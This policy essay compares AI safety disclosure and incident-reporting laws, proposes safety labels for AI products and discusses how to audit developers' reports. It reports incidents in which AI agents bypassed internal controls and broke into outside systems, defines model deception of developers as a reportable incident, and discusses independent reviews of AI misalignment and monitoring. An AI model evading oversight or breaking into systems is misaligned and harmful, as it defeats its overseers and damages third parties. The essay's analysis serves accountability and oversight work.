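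These summaries cover only *catastrophic risk*, which the state laws define as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition includes harm to strangers, which the investor test of materiality mostly leaves out. But it excludes many smaller harms that add up, such as a faulty medical chatbot killing 400 people one at a time. The EU code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

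If C were a large developer, it could comply with SB 53 without publishing any of the figures in its one-page report. It would have to summarise its weapons tests, but it could probably just state, truthfully, that the results were below its own threshold, without mentioning the 400 hours or the 300 attempts. It could leave out its 30% failure rate, because the requests tested were about things like fraud and malware, which mostly fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. It could also leave out the harmless requests that its model refused. The rule-breaking in simulated tasks would matter only if C's own framework treated it as a sign that the model might escape control.

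In the law's findings, the California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law's reporting duties are mandatory but barely standardised, and it only encourages developers to match the industry's best practice. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, to make claims about models easier to verify. This will help researchers search the reports, but without common fields and definitions, a computer can't compare one developer's "low risk" with another's.

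The EU comes closer to requiring figures, but most of them go to officials. A developer must record its model's training compute, training time and energy use, and give the record to the European AI Office on request. Developers that signed the code also send the office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. They publish shorter versions of these reports only where doing so would help to manage the risk.

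### Incidents and what stays confidential

California defines four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

- someone steals, alters or gets into a model's parameters, and a person is hurt or dies as a result
- a catastrophic risk comes true
- the developer loses control of a model, causing injury or death
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

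Deadlines for reporting incidents vary widely. If a developer learned on 1 March that it had lost control of a model and someone had died, but that nobody else was in danger, it would have to tell Illinois within 72 hours, by 4 March. The deadline would be 11 March for a developer following the EU code and 16 March in California. Illinois starts the clock when the developer has facts that support a "reasonable belief" in an incident, which makes it harder to gain time by leaving an investigation unfinished. New York also allows 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

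So far, the definition of a reportable incident has mattered more than the reporting deadline. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI. That is understandable given the law's wording, because three of its four kinds of incident require someone to be hurt or a catastrophe to happen. OpenAI did notify the EU, where a serious cybersecurity breach counts as a reportable incident.

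The EU's definition also leaves some doubt about what developers must report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI has not said whether it told the European AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the duty covers may be part of the reason.

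The public learned of this year's incidents from researchers, government evaluators, the companies that models broke into and the developers. GovAI takes this as a sign that the reporting laws have gaps. It recommends that the laws cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, and require independent investigations of serious incidents. All 15 of C's incidents were near misses or caused limited harm, so C might have nothing to report under California's current definition.

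A wider reporting duty would send officials many trivial reports, and a small office could miss an important one. This would be less of a problem if developers graded each near miss by the harm that would have followed. In California and Illinois, the reports go to state emergency agencies, which are used to handling disasters but not to judging AI models. New York is creating a new office within its Department of Financial Services. Illinois will charge each large developer a share of the law's administrative costs, similar to the levy that funds American accounting standards.

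The public won't see individual reports in California or Illinois, because both states exempt the reports from their freedom of information laws. Each state will publish anonymous totals once a year, California from January 2027 and Illinois from January 2029. Readers might learn that developers filed nine reports, for example, but not that one developer filed five of them. Mine owners, in contrast, must report an imminent danger under their own names, and the evidence that disclosure made mines safer comes from that system of named reports.

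Large developers in California also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The summary resembles the 90-day reports that Charnock and colleagues proposed, but it is confidential, and the law doesn't list what it must contain.

Developers may also redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The trade secret exception is the most worrying, because a developer could plausibly claim that its test methods are trade secrets, leaving readers with results they can't interpret.

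### Why the laws settle for descriptions

The first American requirement was closer to reporting data. Biden's executive order required companies training models above the threshold to tell the federal government about their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly, but it never finished the rule because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper by Noam Kolt, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, argued more broadly that developers should give safety-critical information to governments, other companies and civil society, partly so that officials could write better-targeted rules.

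California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, would have gone well beyond disclosure and required developers to be able to shut down their models. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned the expert report whose "trust but verify" approach shaped SB 53.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators who act early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold most of the expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and officials get the power to check. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster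 than detailed rules can follow.

That is a good argument against fixing safety limits in a statute, but a weaker one against fixing definitions. If the purpose is to gather evidence for later laws, ten developers that answer the same question in the same way produce better evidence than ten that each choose their own. Locking in a bad test is a real danger, but a regulator can replace a test more easily than a legislature can. New York is probably the best placed of the three states to add common figures, because its new office can write rules. In California, SB 53 authorises the emergency services office to adopt reporting regulations only to recognise equivalent federal rules.

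Politics also explains much of what these laws require. CSIS shows that the ambitious state bills failed, while those that matched what companies already did became law. Developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so laws requiring frameworks were the easiest to pass. California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York dropped a similar duty after fierce opposition. Only Illinois kept such a requirement. The same few companies, researchers and campaign groups advised on most of these texts in both Europe and America.

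The state laws do give frameworks some force, because a state can fine a large developer that breaks its own. But this also makes precise promises risky. A developer that promises 1,000 hours of testing breaks its framework by stopping at 950, while one that promises "appropriate" testing can hardly break it. Law firms already tell companies to keep ESG statements vague for similar reasons. Readers may notice a vague framework, and developers must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but it is hard to fine a company for promising too little.

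### What companies disclose without a duty

Voluntary disclosure had been getting worse before SB 53 took effect. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they make public. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall probably reflects new questions and the addition of companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Companies disclosed least about their training data, what happened after people started using their models, and their training compute, which determines which companies the laws cover.

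CSIS cites two other scorecards from the same period. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for abilities linked to large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. A tracker of companies' safety promises from a 2024 summit in Seoul gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. Campaigners chose the criteria for both scorecards. The grades are based on documents, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly.

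These results are a useful baseline for judging SB 53. They also support the legislature's complaint that companies' reports were not "consistent and sufficient", which is the usual argument for requiring disclosure rather than leaving it voluntary.

### Proposals for stronger duties

The United States has no federal law requiring AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models, as CNA explained in September 2026. The SEC's cybersecurity rule covers only listed companies, and only incidents that matter to investors. A developer that finds alarming behaviour in testing may therefore have no clear federal duty to report it.

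In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act modelled largely on the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with those laws in detail. The draft drops California's requirement that the deaths or damage come from a single incident, and it counts incidents even if they cause no actual harm. But it leaves out models that deceive their developers, keeps the 15-day deadline and exempts companies with revenue under $50 million from even the basic duties. It would also stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate model development, which would probably include all three state laws. Companies would then have only one set of reports to write, but states could not try out better requirements during that time.

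By early December, according to the newsletter Transformer, members of Congress had put forward three stronger proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have models evaluated and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. A regulator with these powers could use comparable figures when deciding whether to block a model.

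None of the three is close to becoming law. A bill would need two-thirds of both houses to survive a presidential veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, a podcast host who campaigns for AI safety laws, doubts that a strong bill could get that many votes, even after the Democrats' large gains in November. He sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress might. For now, the White House relies on voluntary promises. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* lists four: internal controls, a team to run them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the team. Cato suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break them, but none of the four is a promise to publish results.

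California may be the first to act. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that on 18 November an expert group convened by Governor Newsom recommended that the state set baseline safety standards itself, widen incident reporting and take the power to order a shutdown in an emergency. The legislature returns on 7 December. State standards would provide a common benchmark for developers' reports, much as legal limits did for the water suppliers' reports.

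### How far a government can compel speech

In the United States, the First Amendment restricts laws that force companies to speak. Courts are most lenient when a law makes a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, a standard from a 1985 Supreme Court case on lawyers' advertising. A case about minerals shows how a safety disclosure requirement could fail in court.

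The Dodd-Frank Act, which required companies to include mine safety citations in their reports, also covered minerals whose sale financed war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Under the SEC's rule, companies that used tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold had to investigate where it came from, and some had to file a report on their suppliers. If a company could not rule out that its minerals had financed armed groups, it had to state in the report and on its website that its products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

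In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, a federal appeals court struck down that statement in 2014 and reaffirmed its decision in 2015. The majority thought the phrase made a company tell customers that its products were morally tainted, which was not a plain fact. A dissenting judge thought the phrase was factual because the rule defined it. The rest of the rule survived, so companies still had to investigate and file. The court also pointed out that the SEC could use the filings to publish its own list.

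An AI law that made C publish its 30% failure rate on a standard test would resemble the part of the rule that survived, while one that made C print "not found to be safe" on its product would resemble the part that the court struck down. A regulator that wants to give the public a blunt verdict would be legally safer publishing its own, based on the figures that C files. A claim-triggered label mostly avoids the problem, because C would need the label only if it called its model safe, and the Constitution doesn't protect misleading advertising.

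Companies could still challenge a requirement to publish figures. Somebody has to decide which requests count as dangerous, and a company could call the list controversial if it included political misinformation. In 2024 another federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle content such as hate speech and extremism, because the reports would reveal opinions on contested political questions. SB 53 also makes companies explain their own policies, though few people dispute that AI should not help with biological weapons. The same court has since temporarily blocked California's requirement to report climate-related financial risk, but not its requirement that companies publish their own emissions. By requiring explanations of policy rather than figures, the states may have chosen the kind of disclosure that is harder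 to defend.

No court seems to have ruled on SB 53 itself. The closest AI case concerns another California law, which makes developers publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and gave away trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to block the law while the case went on. The federal government may bring cases too, since a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, considers the courts a bigger threat to the state's new plans than Congress. According to Wiblin, California's attorney general is also suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks, which the state's own reporting law did not cover.

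## Designing a label for products that claim safety

Legislators could avoid most of the constitutional problems by regulating only sellers who call a product safe. They would have to decide what counts as a safety claim, what carries the label, how much detail the label gives, who awards it and when it lapses. Governments have already made most of these choices for internet routers and smart doorbells, and a few have started making them for AI.

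### What counts as a safety claim

If the rule covered only the word "safe", the invented developer B would switch to "trusted" or put a shield beside its logo. The EU's 2006 regulation on health claims for food addresses this by defining a claim as any message, including a picture or symbol, that "states, suggests or implies" that a food has particular characteristics, unless the law requires the message. A rule for AI might define a safety claim as *any statement, image or symbol, other than one the law requires, that would lead an ordinary buyer to think an AI product is unlikely to cause harm.* Without the exception for required statements, every large developer would have to apply for a label, because California requires them to publish a safety framework.

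| What the seller publishes | Safety claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The safest assistant for your family" | Yes | It is an outright claim |
| A shield beside the product's name | Yes | Buyers would take it as a sign of protection |
| "We take safety seriously" | Depends on the place | It describes the company, but on a sales page it implies that the product is safe |
| "Refuses 95% of requests in the standard fraud test" | A limited one | The seller could publish it without a label if it gives the method and date |
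| "Can make mistakes, so check important answers" | No | It is a warning |
| A safety framework required by California | No | The law requires it |

If sellers can publish specific results without a label, they can still make true but modest claims, much as British rules allow for investment funds. The results would have to come from a test that the standards body recognises. Otherwise, a seller could advertise a score of 95% on an easy test of its own.

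The word "safe" on its own is harder to set criteria for, because it doesn't specify which harm it covers. The EU food rules set a criterion for each claim. For example, a solid food can be called "low fat" only if it has at most 3 grams of fat per 100 grams. For AI, "child-safe" could require meeting criteria for sexual content and self-harm, and "secure" could require meeting criteria for resisting hackers. A seller who wanted to say just "safe" would have to meet all of them, which would give most sellers a good reason to make a more specific claim.

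### Model, application or company

Suppose a bank builds an assistant on developer C's model, which answers 30% of a set of dangerous requests. The bank adds a filter that catches 95% of those answers, so only 1.5% of the requests succeed. The assistant would qualify for a label that allows up to 5%, and the bank could honestly claim it. But the label is no evidence that C's model is safe, and C also sells the model to businesses that add no filter. The rules should therefore stop C from advertising that its model powers forty labelled products.

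A safe model doesn't guarantee a safe application. A business can connect a well-tested model to a customer database or let it make payments, creating dangers that the model's tests didn't cover. Labels for buyers should therefore go on applications and name the version, settings and intended users that the assessment covered.

Labels on companies are useful mainly to other companies. Singapore has a Cyber Trust mark for organisations, separate from its product labels. Operators of critical infrastructure must obtain the mark's highest level by the end of 2027 for systems that support their business, according to Rajah & Tann's *Facilitating the Safe Adoption of AI* (2026). Such a mark shows how an organisation manages risk, which matters to a business choosing a supplier. But many people who saw one on a chatbot's home page would probably think somebody had tested the chatbot.

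Some product laws don't cover software. Britain's Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 covers tangible items, so ministers would probably need another law to require a label on a website chatbot. The American Cyber Trust Mark covers internet-connected devices that send radio signals, along with the apps and remote services needed to use them. A smart speaker could earn the mark, but the speaker's assistant could not if it were offered on a website. The EU's AI Act covers software directly. The European Commission's *Article 48*, part of its online guide to the Act, explains that high-risk systems supplied digitally can carry a digital mark that users can easily reach from the system's interface.

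### Singapore's chatbot info card

A label can be a single pass mark, a graded scale or a panel of facts. The most developed panel for AI is the "chatbot info card" from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology. It appeared on 20 July 2026 in guidelines for companies that offer chatbots to the public, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display 'info cards'* reports that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared the card to a medicine label.

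IMDA interviewed local chatbot users and built the card around the four questions they cared about:

- What can the chatbot do, and what can't it do?
- How reliable and safe is it?
- How does the company use and protect users' data?
- How can users report a problem?

The company should give at least one "substantive disclosure" under each question, which is a concrete statement that users can act on. A warning that the chatbot makes factual errors and that users should check its answers before important decisions would count, but "We take safety seriously" would not. The company should also show a short safety statement and a link to the card when someone first uses the chatbot, and keep the card easy to find afterward.

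IMDA also suggests what a fuller card could cover. Under reliability and safety, it lists harmful content, risks to younger users, bad advice on subjects such as health and law, emotional dependence, and errors in professional work. For each risk, a company could describe its safeguards, how it knows they work, what dangers remain and what users should do. It can describe its testing in words without publishing scores. A company that builds on someone else's model needs to disclose only what it can reasonably find out, so it doesn't have to vouch for the model developer's internal tests.

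The card informs people but doesn't certify anything. An airline could meet the minimum in four sentences saying that its assistant answers questions about flights but not legal questions, that it makes mistakes, that the airline keeps conversations for 90 days, and that complaints go to a certain address. These statements could all be true and useful without telling a customer whether the assistant gets 1% or 20% of its answers wrong. Nobody has to approve the card before the airline publishes it, and even an excellent card doesn't show that the chatbot works well.

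IMDA deliberately set no universal safety thresholds, which it thinks "may be impractical" because risks vary so much between applications and contexts. It would instead have companies state their own safety commitments, so that the public can hold companies to them. IMDA is probably right that no single threshold could suit an airline's assistant, a companion app and a general chatbot. But that argument is weaker against a threshold for one kind of product and one kind of harm, such as sexual content in homework helpers for children under 13. Letting companies choose their own commitments also rewards vague ones, as it does with the safety frameworks that American states require.

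The guidelines are voluntary. Google, Meta, Singapore Airlines and the banks DBS and OCBC are among the companies that intend to use them "as a reference" over the next six to twelve months, which is a weak commitment. In September a member of parliament asked whether the government would make such disclosures compulsory for sensitive uses, such as those involving health, children or personal data. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), replied that the guidelines were a voluntary baseline and that, when addressing specific risks, it would also consider how companies deploy the technology, what harm might follow and how well existing measures work.

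### Schemes that grade or certify

Singapore has graded the security of smart devices since 2020. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT Publication No. 2 Scheme Specifications* (2025) defines four levels, and its *CLS(IoT) Updates* (2025) lists the application fees in Singapore dollars.

| Level | What the maker must show | Independent testing | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
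| 1 | No shared default passwords, a way to receive reports of flaws, and software updates | None, but a laboratory reviews the maker's evidence | $57 |
| 2 | Every mandatory requirement of a European security standard | None, but a laboratory reviews the maker's evidence | $142 |
| 3 | The same, plus secure design and maintenance | Laboratory scans the software for known flaws and malware | $633 |
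| 4 | The same as level 3 | Laboratory also tries to break into the device | $2,347 |

These levels combine how much the maker promises with how strong the evidence is, and an AI label should show the two separately. A buyer who sees one star may think the device passed an easy test, even though nobody outside the company has tested it.

The scheme has received applications for more than 1,000 products, according to Digital Watch's *Singapore and Japan launch mutual recognition of IoT cybersecurity labels*, and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* listed 516 in February 2026. But these totals are weak evidence of voluntary demand, because home routers sold in Singapore have to meet Level 1. Slides from ITU (2023), the UN telecommunications agency, show that 49% of the products were Wi-Fi routers and 82% of applications were for Level 1.

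The American equivalent, the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, still isn't on any product. The Biden administration announced it in July 2023, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules for it the next year. Under the FCC's *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024), the label combines a simple mark with a QR code that links to product details in a public registry. The programme lost its lead administrator in December 2025, and the FCC named a new one in April 2026.

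In October the FCC asked for comments on the design, renewal and enforcement of its Cyber Trust Mark label, and it now hopes to have labels on products in 2027, according to The Legal 500's *FCC Moves To Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026). The notice appeared in the Federal Register on 23 November, so comments should close on 23 December. The FCC still has to decide on the security requirements and tests.

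The EU's CE mark, by contrast, is mandatory whether or not the seller claims that its product is safe. AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, will have to carry it. The European Commission's *Article 43*, which gives the Act's wording from before this year's amendments, shows that the providers of most of the listed systems do their own assessments. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and that assessor's identification number must appear after the mark. The CE mark on hiring software will therefore usually mean only that the provider has assessed its own product.

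The EU postponed these duties this year. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The original date was 2 August 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Most chatbots don't count as high-risk, so the mark will not help someone choose between them.

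Voluntary marks fill some of the gap. The German certification company TÜV SÜD sells a test mark for AI products that the Act treats as low-risk. The Swiss Digital Trust Label, based on *Digital Trust Criteria* (2024), goes to online services that pass an outside audit of their security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes Germany's MISSION KI standard, under which an organisation grades its own system from A to D on many points and then works out whether the system passes overall. Outside validation is optional.

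Benchmark grades come closest to what a safety label would need to measure. MLCommons, an industry consortium, launched AILuminate in December 2024 to grade chat models from Poor to Excellent on their answers to hazardous prompts. A model graded Excellent gives unacceptable answers to fewer than 0.1% of the prompts. The lower grades depend on how a model compares with a set of reference models, so its grade could fall without any change in its behaviour if the consortium chose safer reference models.

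### Where to put the pass mark

Any label with a cut-off has to turn an uncertain score into a yes or a no. Suppose an AI assistant needs 95% on a 500-question safety test. A product that gets 474 questions right (94.8%) fails, while one that gets 476 right (95.2%) passes. That two-answer gap could easily be chance, because a product that is truly right 95% of the time could score anywhere from 93% to 97%. Testers would need about 23,000 questions per product before a gap of 0.4 points was unlikely to be chance.

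A product with a true rate of 94% has about a 20% chance of passing the 500-question test, and one with a true rate of 96% has about an 11% chance of failing. Over five attempts, the 94% product has about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once, so the rules have to limit retests or count every attempt.

The assessor can protect buyers by setting the pass mark above 95%. If no more than one in twenty products with a true rate of 95% should pass, the pass mark on 500 questions has to be 484, or 96.8%. But a product with a true rate of 96% would then pass only about a fifth of the time. With 5,000 questions, a pass mark of about 95.5% gives buyers the same protection, and the 96% product nearly always passes. The larger test costs more, mostly because people have to mark the answers, which would take 83 hours at a minute each. These pass marks and pass rates assume that the questions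 are independent.

Companies also aim to just meet a label's cut-offs. In 2022 the economist Sébastien Houde reported that refrigerator makers in the United States offered clusters of models that just met the requirements for Energy Star, a voluntary efficiency label, and charged more for them. Window stickers on American cars give fuel economy in whole miles per gallon, and in 2012 the economists James Sallee and Joel Slemrod found unusually many cars whose exact figure was just high enough to round up.

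A developer that improves its assistant from 92% to 95.1% to earn a label has made it safer. But a developer at 98% has little reason to stay there, especially if its filters annoy customers. Near the threshold, preparing for the test may also be cheaper than improving the product.

A graded scale makes each boundary matter less, because a seller that just misses one drops a grade and keeps the label. But it has more boundaries, so testers need more questions to place a product between them. Printing the score and its range beside the mark would be simpler. Shoppers could still look only at the mark, and journalists could see that 94.8% and 95.2% are practically the same result.

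### Who awards it, and at what cost

In Singapore a government agency awards the label, and approved laboratories do most of the work. The American plan uses private administrators supervised by the FCC. UL (Underwriters Laboratories), whose mark appears on electrical goods, was to lead them, but it withdrew partly because the FCC's chairman was concerned about UL's ties to China. The FCC is asking whether enough administrators are competing to keep fees down. A scheme that depends on one private leader can stall when that leader leaves, which is a good reason for the government to own the label's name and criteria.

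Labels that sellers award themselves add little to a safety claim. Singapore seems to have moved away from them, since in April 2025 it stopped processing applications for the two lowest levels of its label unless an approved laboratory had reviewed them first. An AI label should require at least that review, and an unqualified claim of "safe" should require independent testing.

Singapore's application fees are small, though makers have to hire the laboratory. If other countries recognise the label, makers can avoid paying for the same tests twice. Japan recently became the fifth country to agree to recognise Singapore's label, after Finland, Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and a device with a Finnish, German or Korean label can get Singapore's for $51. Such recognition would matter even more for AI, because a chatbot can launch in a hundred countries on the same day.

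### When the label lapses

Singapore's device label is valid for as long as the maker supplies security updates, up to three years, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore. The FCC has proposed renewal every three years, with sample checks of products on sale and extra checks after reported attacks. A router changes little in three years, but a company can replace the model behind its chatbot overnight without changing the name or label on the screen.

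An AI label should therefore apply to a tested version and lapse when something important changes. IMDA's advice on when to update the info card is a good starting list of such changes. It includes switching to a model that responds very differently on safety-sensitive subjects, making filters much stricter or looser, adding abilities such as web browsing, and finding that many people use the chatbot for something risky that it wasn't built for. Cosmetic changes and routine security patches usually wouldn't count.

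The EU similarly requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes in a system that keeps learning don't count if the provider planned and documented them in advance. High-risk systems already on the market when the new duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so sellers have a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as small.

The seller shouldn't be the only judge of which updates are significant. An assessor could automatically rerun a secret set of 500 questions after every update at little cost. A drop in the score from 97% to 96% could easily be chance, but a drop of three points would be enough to suspend the label until a full test. A digital label makes this practical, because the assessor can change it in the registry the same day. Even without updates, the label should probably expire after a year, since attackers keep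 finding new ways around old safeguards.

### Sellers who make no claim

Developer C, which never mentions safety, needs no label. The rules can make staying silent about safety the sensible choice. The FCC declined to give companies that use the Cyber Trust Mark a "safe harbor", or protection from lawsuits if they follow the rules, and it did not override state law. A company whose doorbell gets hacked may be easier to sue if it had displayed the mark. The Legal 500 therefore advises manufacturers to weigh the mark's commercial advantage against the legal risk of making claims about security.

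Full immunity would be too generous, because a labelled product can still hurt people. A narrower protection would treat the label as good evidence that the word "safe" wasn't misleading, but leave the seller liable for harm it carelessly causes.

Large buyers can also push companies to apply for a label. According to *MISSION KI*, from the German technology organisation VDE, one purpose of the MISSION KI standard is to let public authorities compare AI products when they buy them. If a school system bought only labelled AI tutors, every tutor company would have a reason to apply, including those that had never advertised safety.

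The most direct answer is to make one level of the label compulsory. MDDI's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026) announced that Singapore would raise its minimum for home routers from Level 1 to Level 2 by 2027, and the government is considering Level 2 for internet-connected cameras. Router makers need the label to sell there, so they can't avoid it by saying nothing. Singapore could raise the requirement in steps because it had used a working test for years. A legislature could do the same for AI products for children after a few years of voluntary labelling, and leave the label optional for a tool that sorts a company's invoices.

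### The case for labels, and for building them on reported figures

Labels suit people who won't read a report, and the experiment with coloured fund categories suggests that a clear format can change what buyers choose. A label also helps a developer that spent money on safety show buyers that its product is better. Without one, a careless developer can also write "safe" on the box, and it has lower costs. Labels make advertising easier to police too, since a regulator only has to check whether a seller that used the word had qualified to use it. The case for a label is strongest where the buyer or the buyer's family bears the harm, as when a parent chooses a homework helper.

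A label could draw its evidence from figures that a disclosure duty already makes developers publish. Suppose forty businesses build assistants on C's model, testing the model costs $50,000, and testing what each business added costs $5,000. Repeating both tests for each label would cost $2.2 million. If the model were tested once and assessors relied on C's published results, the total would be $250,000. The results would also use common definitions, and businesses wouldn't have to guess how C tested its model, the way fund managers had to guess at emissions.

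Mandatory reporting would also help expose gaming. If only labelled products had published scores, a cluster just above the pass mark might be the visible part of an ordinary spread. If every developer has to publish, analysts can check for a suspicious gap just below the mark. But developers would have more reason to manipulate a figure that decides who may advertise safety, and a mistake in C's results would carry over into all forty labels.

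C's figures also cover only the kinds of requests C tested. A failure rate measured on business customers' requests is poor evidence that an app for ten-year-olds is safe, so the assessor would still have to test that app with children's questions. Each figure also applies only to the model version tested. Developers could file a new figure with each major update, and labels that relied on the old one would lapse after a short notice period. If C's failure rate rose from 4% to 7% in March, the businesses using its model might have until June to add a filter, switch to another model or stop calling their assistants safe.

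## Checking reports and labels

If C publishes a wrong failure rate, forty businesses could base their safety labels on it, so someone other than C has to check the figure. A checker can confirm that C calculated the rate as the rules define it, that C left out nothing the rules require, and that C's figures justify its conclusion. These checks require very different amounts of access and judgement.

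### What a checker can confirm

Calculation is the easiest to check, and two competent checkers should agree. C reported that its model answered 180 of 600 dangerous requests. A checker with the test records can recount the answers, re-mark a sample and confirm that the testers used the version on sale.

Completeness is harder to check, because the checker is looking for something that isn't in the report. Financial auditors trace published figures back to the records to catch invented figures, and trace records forward to the report to catch omissions. Suppose C has 1,000 records of possible incidents and left five real incidents out of its report. An auditor who reads 100 records at random has about a 41% chance of finding at least one of the five, and would have to read about 450 for a 95% chance. These figures assume that C handed over all its records.

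Anthropic initially undercounted its own incidents. After Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents on 30 July, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August, staff assembling records for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and they found a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

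Whether a conclusion is justified is a matter of judgement, and two competent checkers can disagree about it.

| What the company publishes | Calculated as defined? | Anything left out? | Conclusion justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required figures | Needs checking | Needs checking | Only if the company adds a conclusion |
| A claim-triggered label | Needs checking | Needs checking, including failed attempts at the test | Mostly settled by the pass mark |
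| A written risk assessment | Needs checking where it has figures | Needs checking | Needs checking most of all |

Checking is fairly mechanical when a disclosure rule requires figures or a label has a pass mark. The American state laws instead require large developers to summarise their own risk assessments, which are the hardest documents to check.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

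The best public example of checking a conclusion comes from October 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Its reasons were that the models probably lack strong abilities to do harm covertly, that the misbehaviour Anthropic knows about would do little damage, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm from any such misalignment.

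Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on trust in the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

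The reason for the verdict matters more here than the verdict itself. A finding that the risk is low because the models are weak no longer holds once the company trains a stronger model, while a finding based on good safeguards might last longer. A label or newspaper headline that said only "independently reviewed: low risk" would leave out the reason.

The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a careful reader of the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since showing what a monitor misses also shows people how to evade it. But this case shows that redactions can change a conclusion, so someone outside the company has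 to read the full text.

Jurkovic and colleagues make clear that the check was light. They worked only from the internal report, so they could judge whether its evidence supported the conclusion but not whether Anthropic had gathered all the evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR changed some wording and methods after the company's comments but none of its conclusions.

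Anthropic claimed in February that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this claim, which depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, about one in six of their colleagues could still disagree.

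With more access, METR reached further conclusions in a study published in November, for which it analysed internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. It also estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

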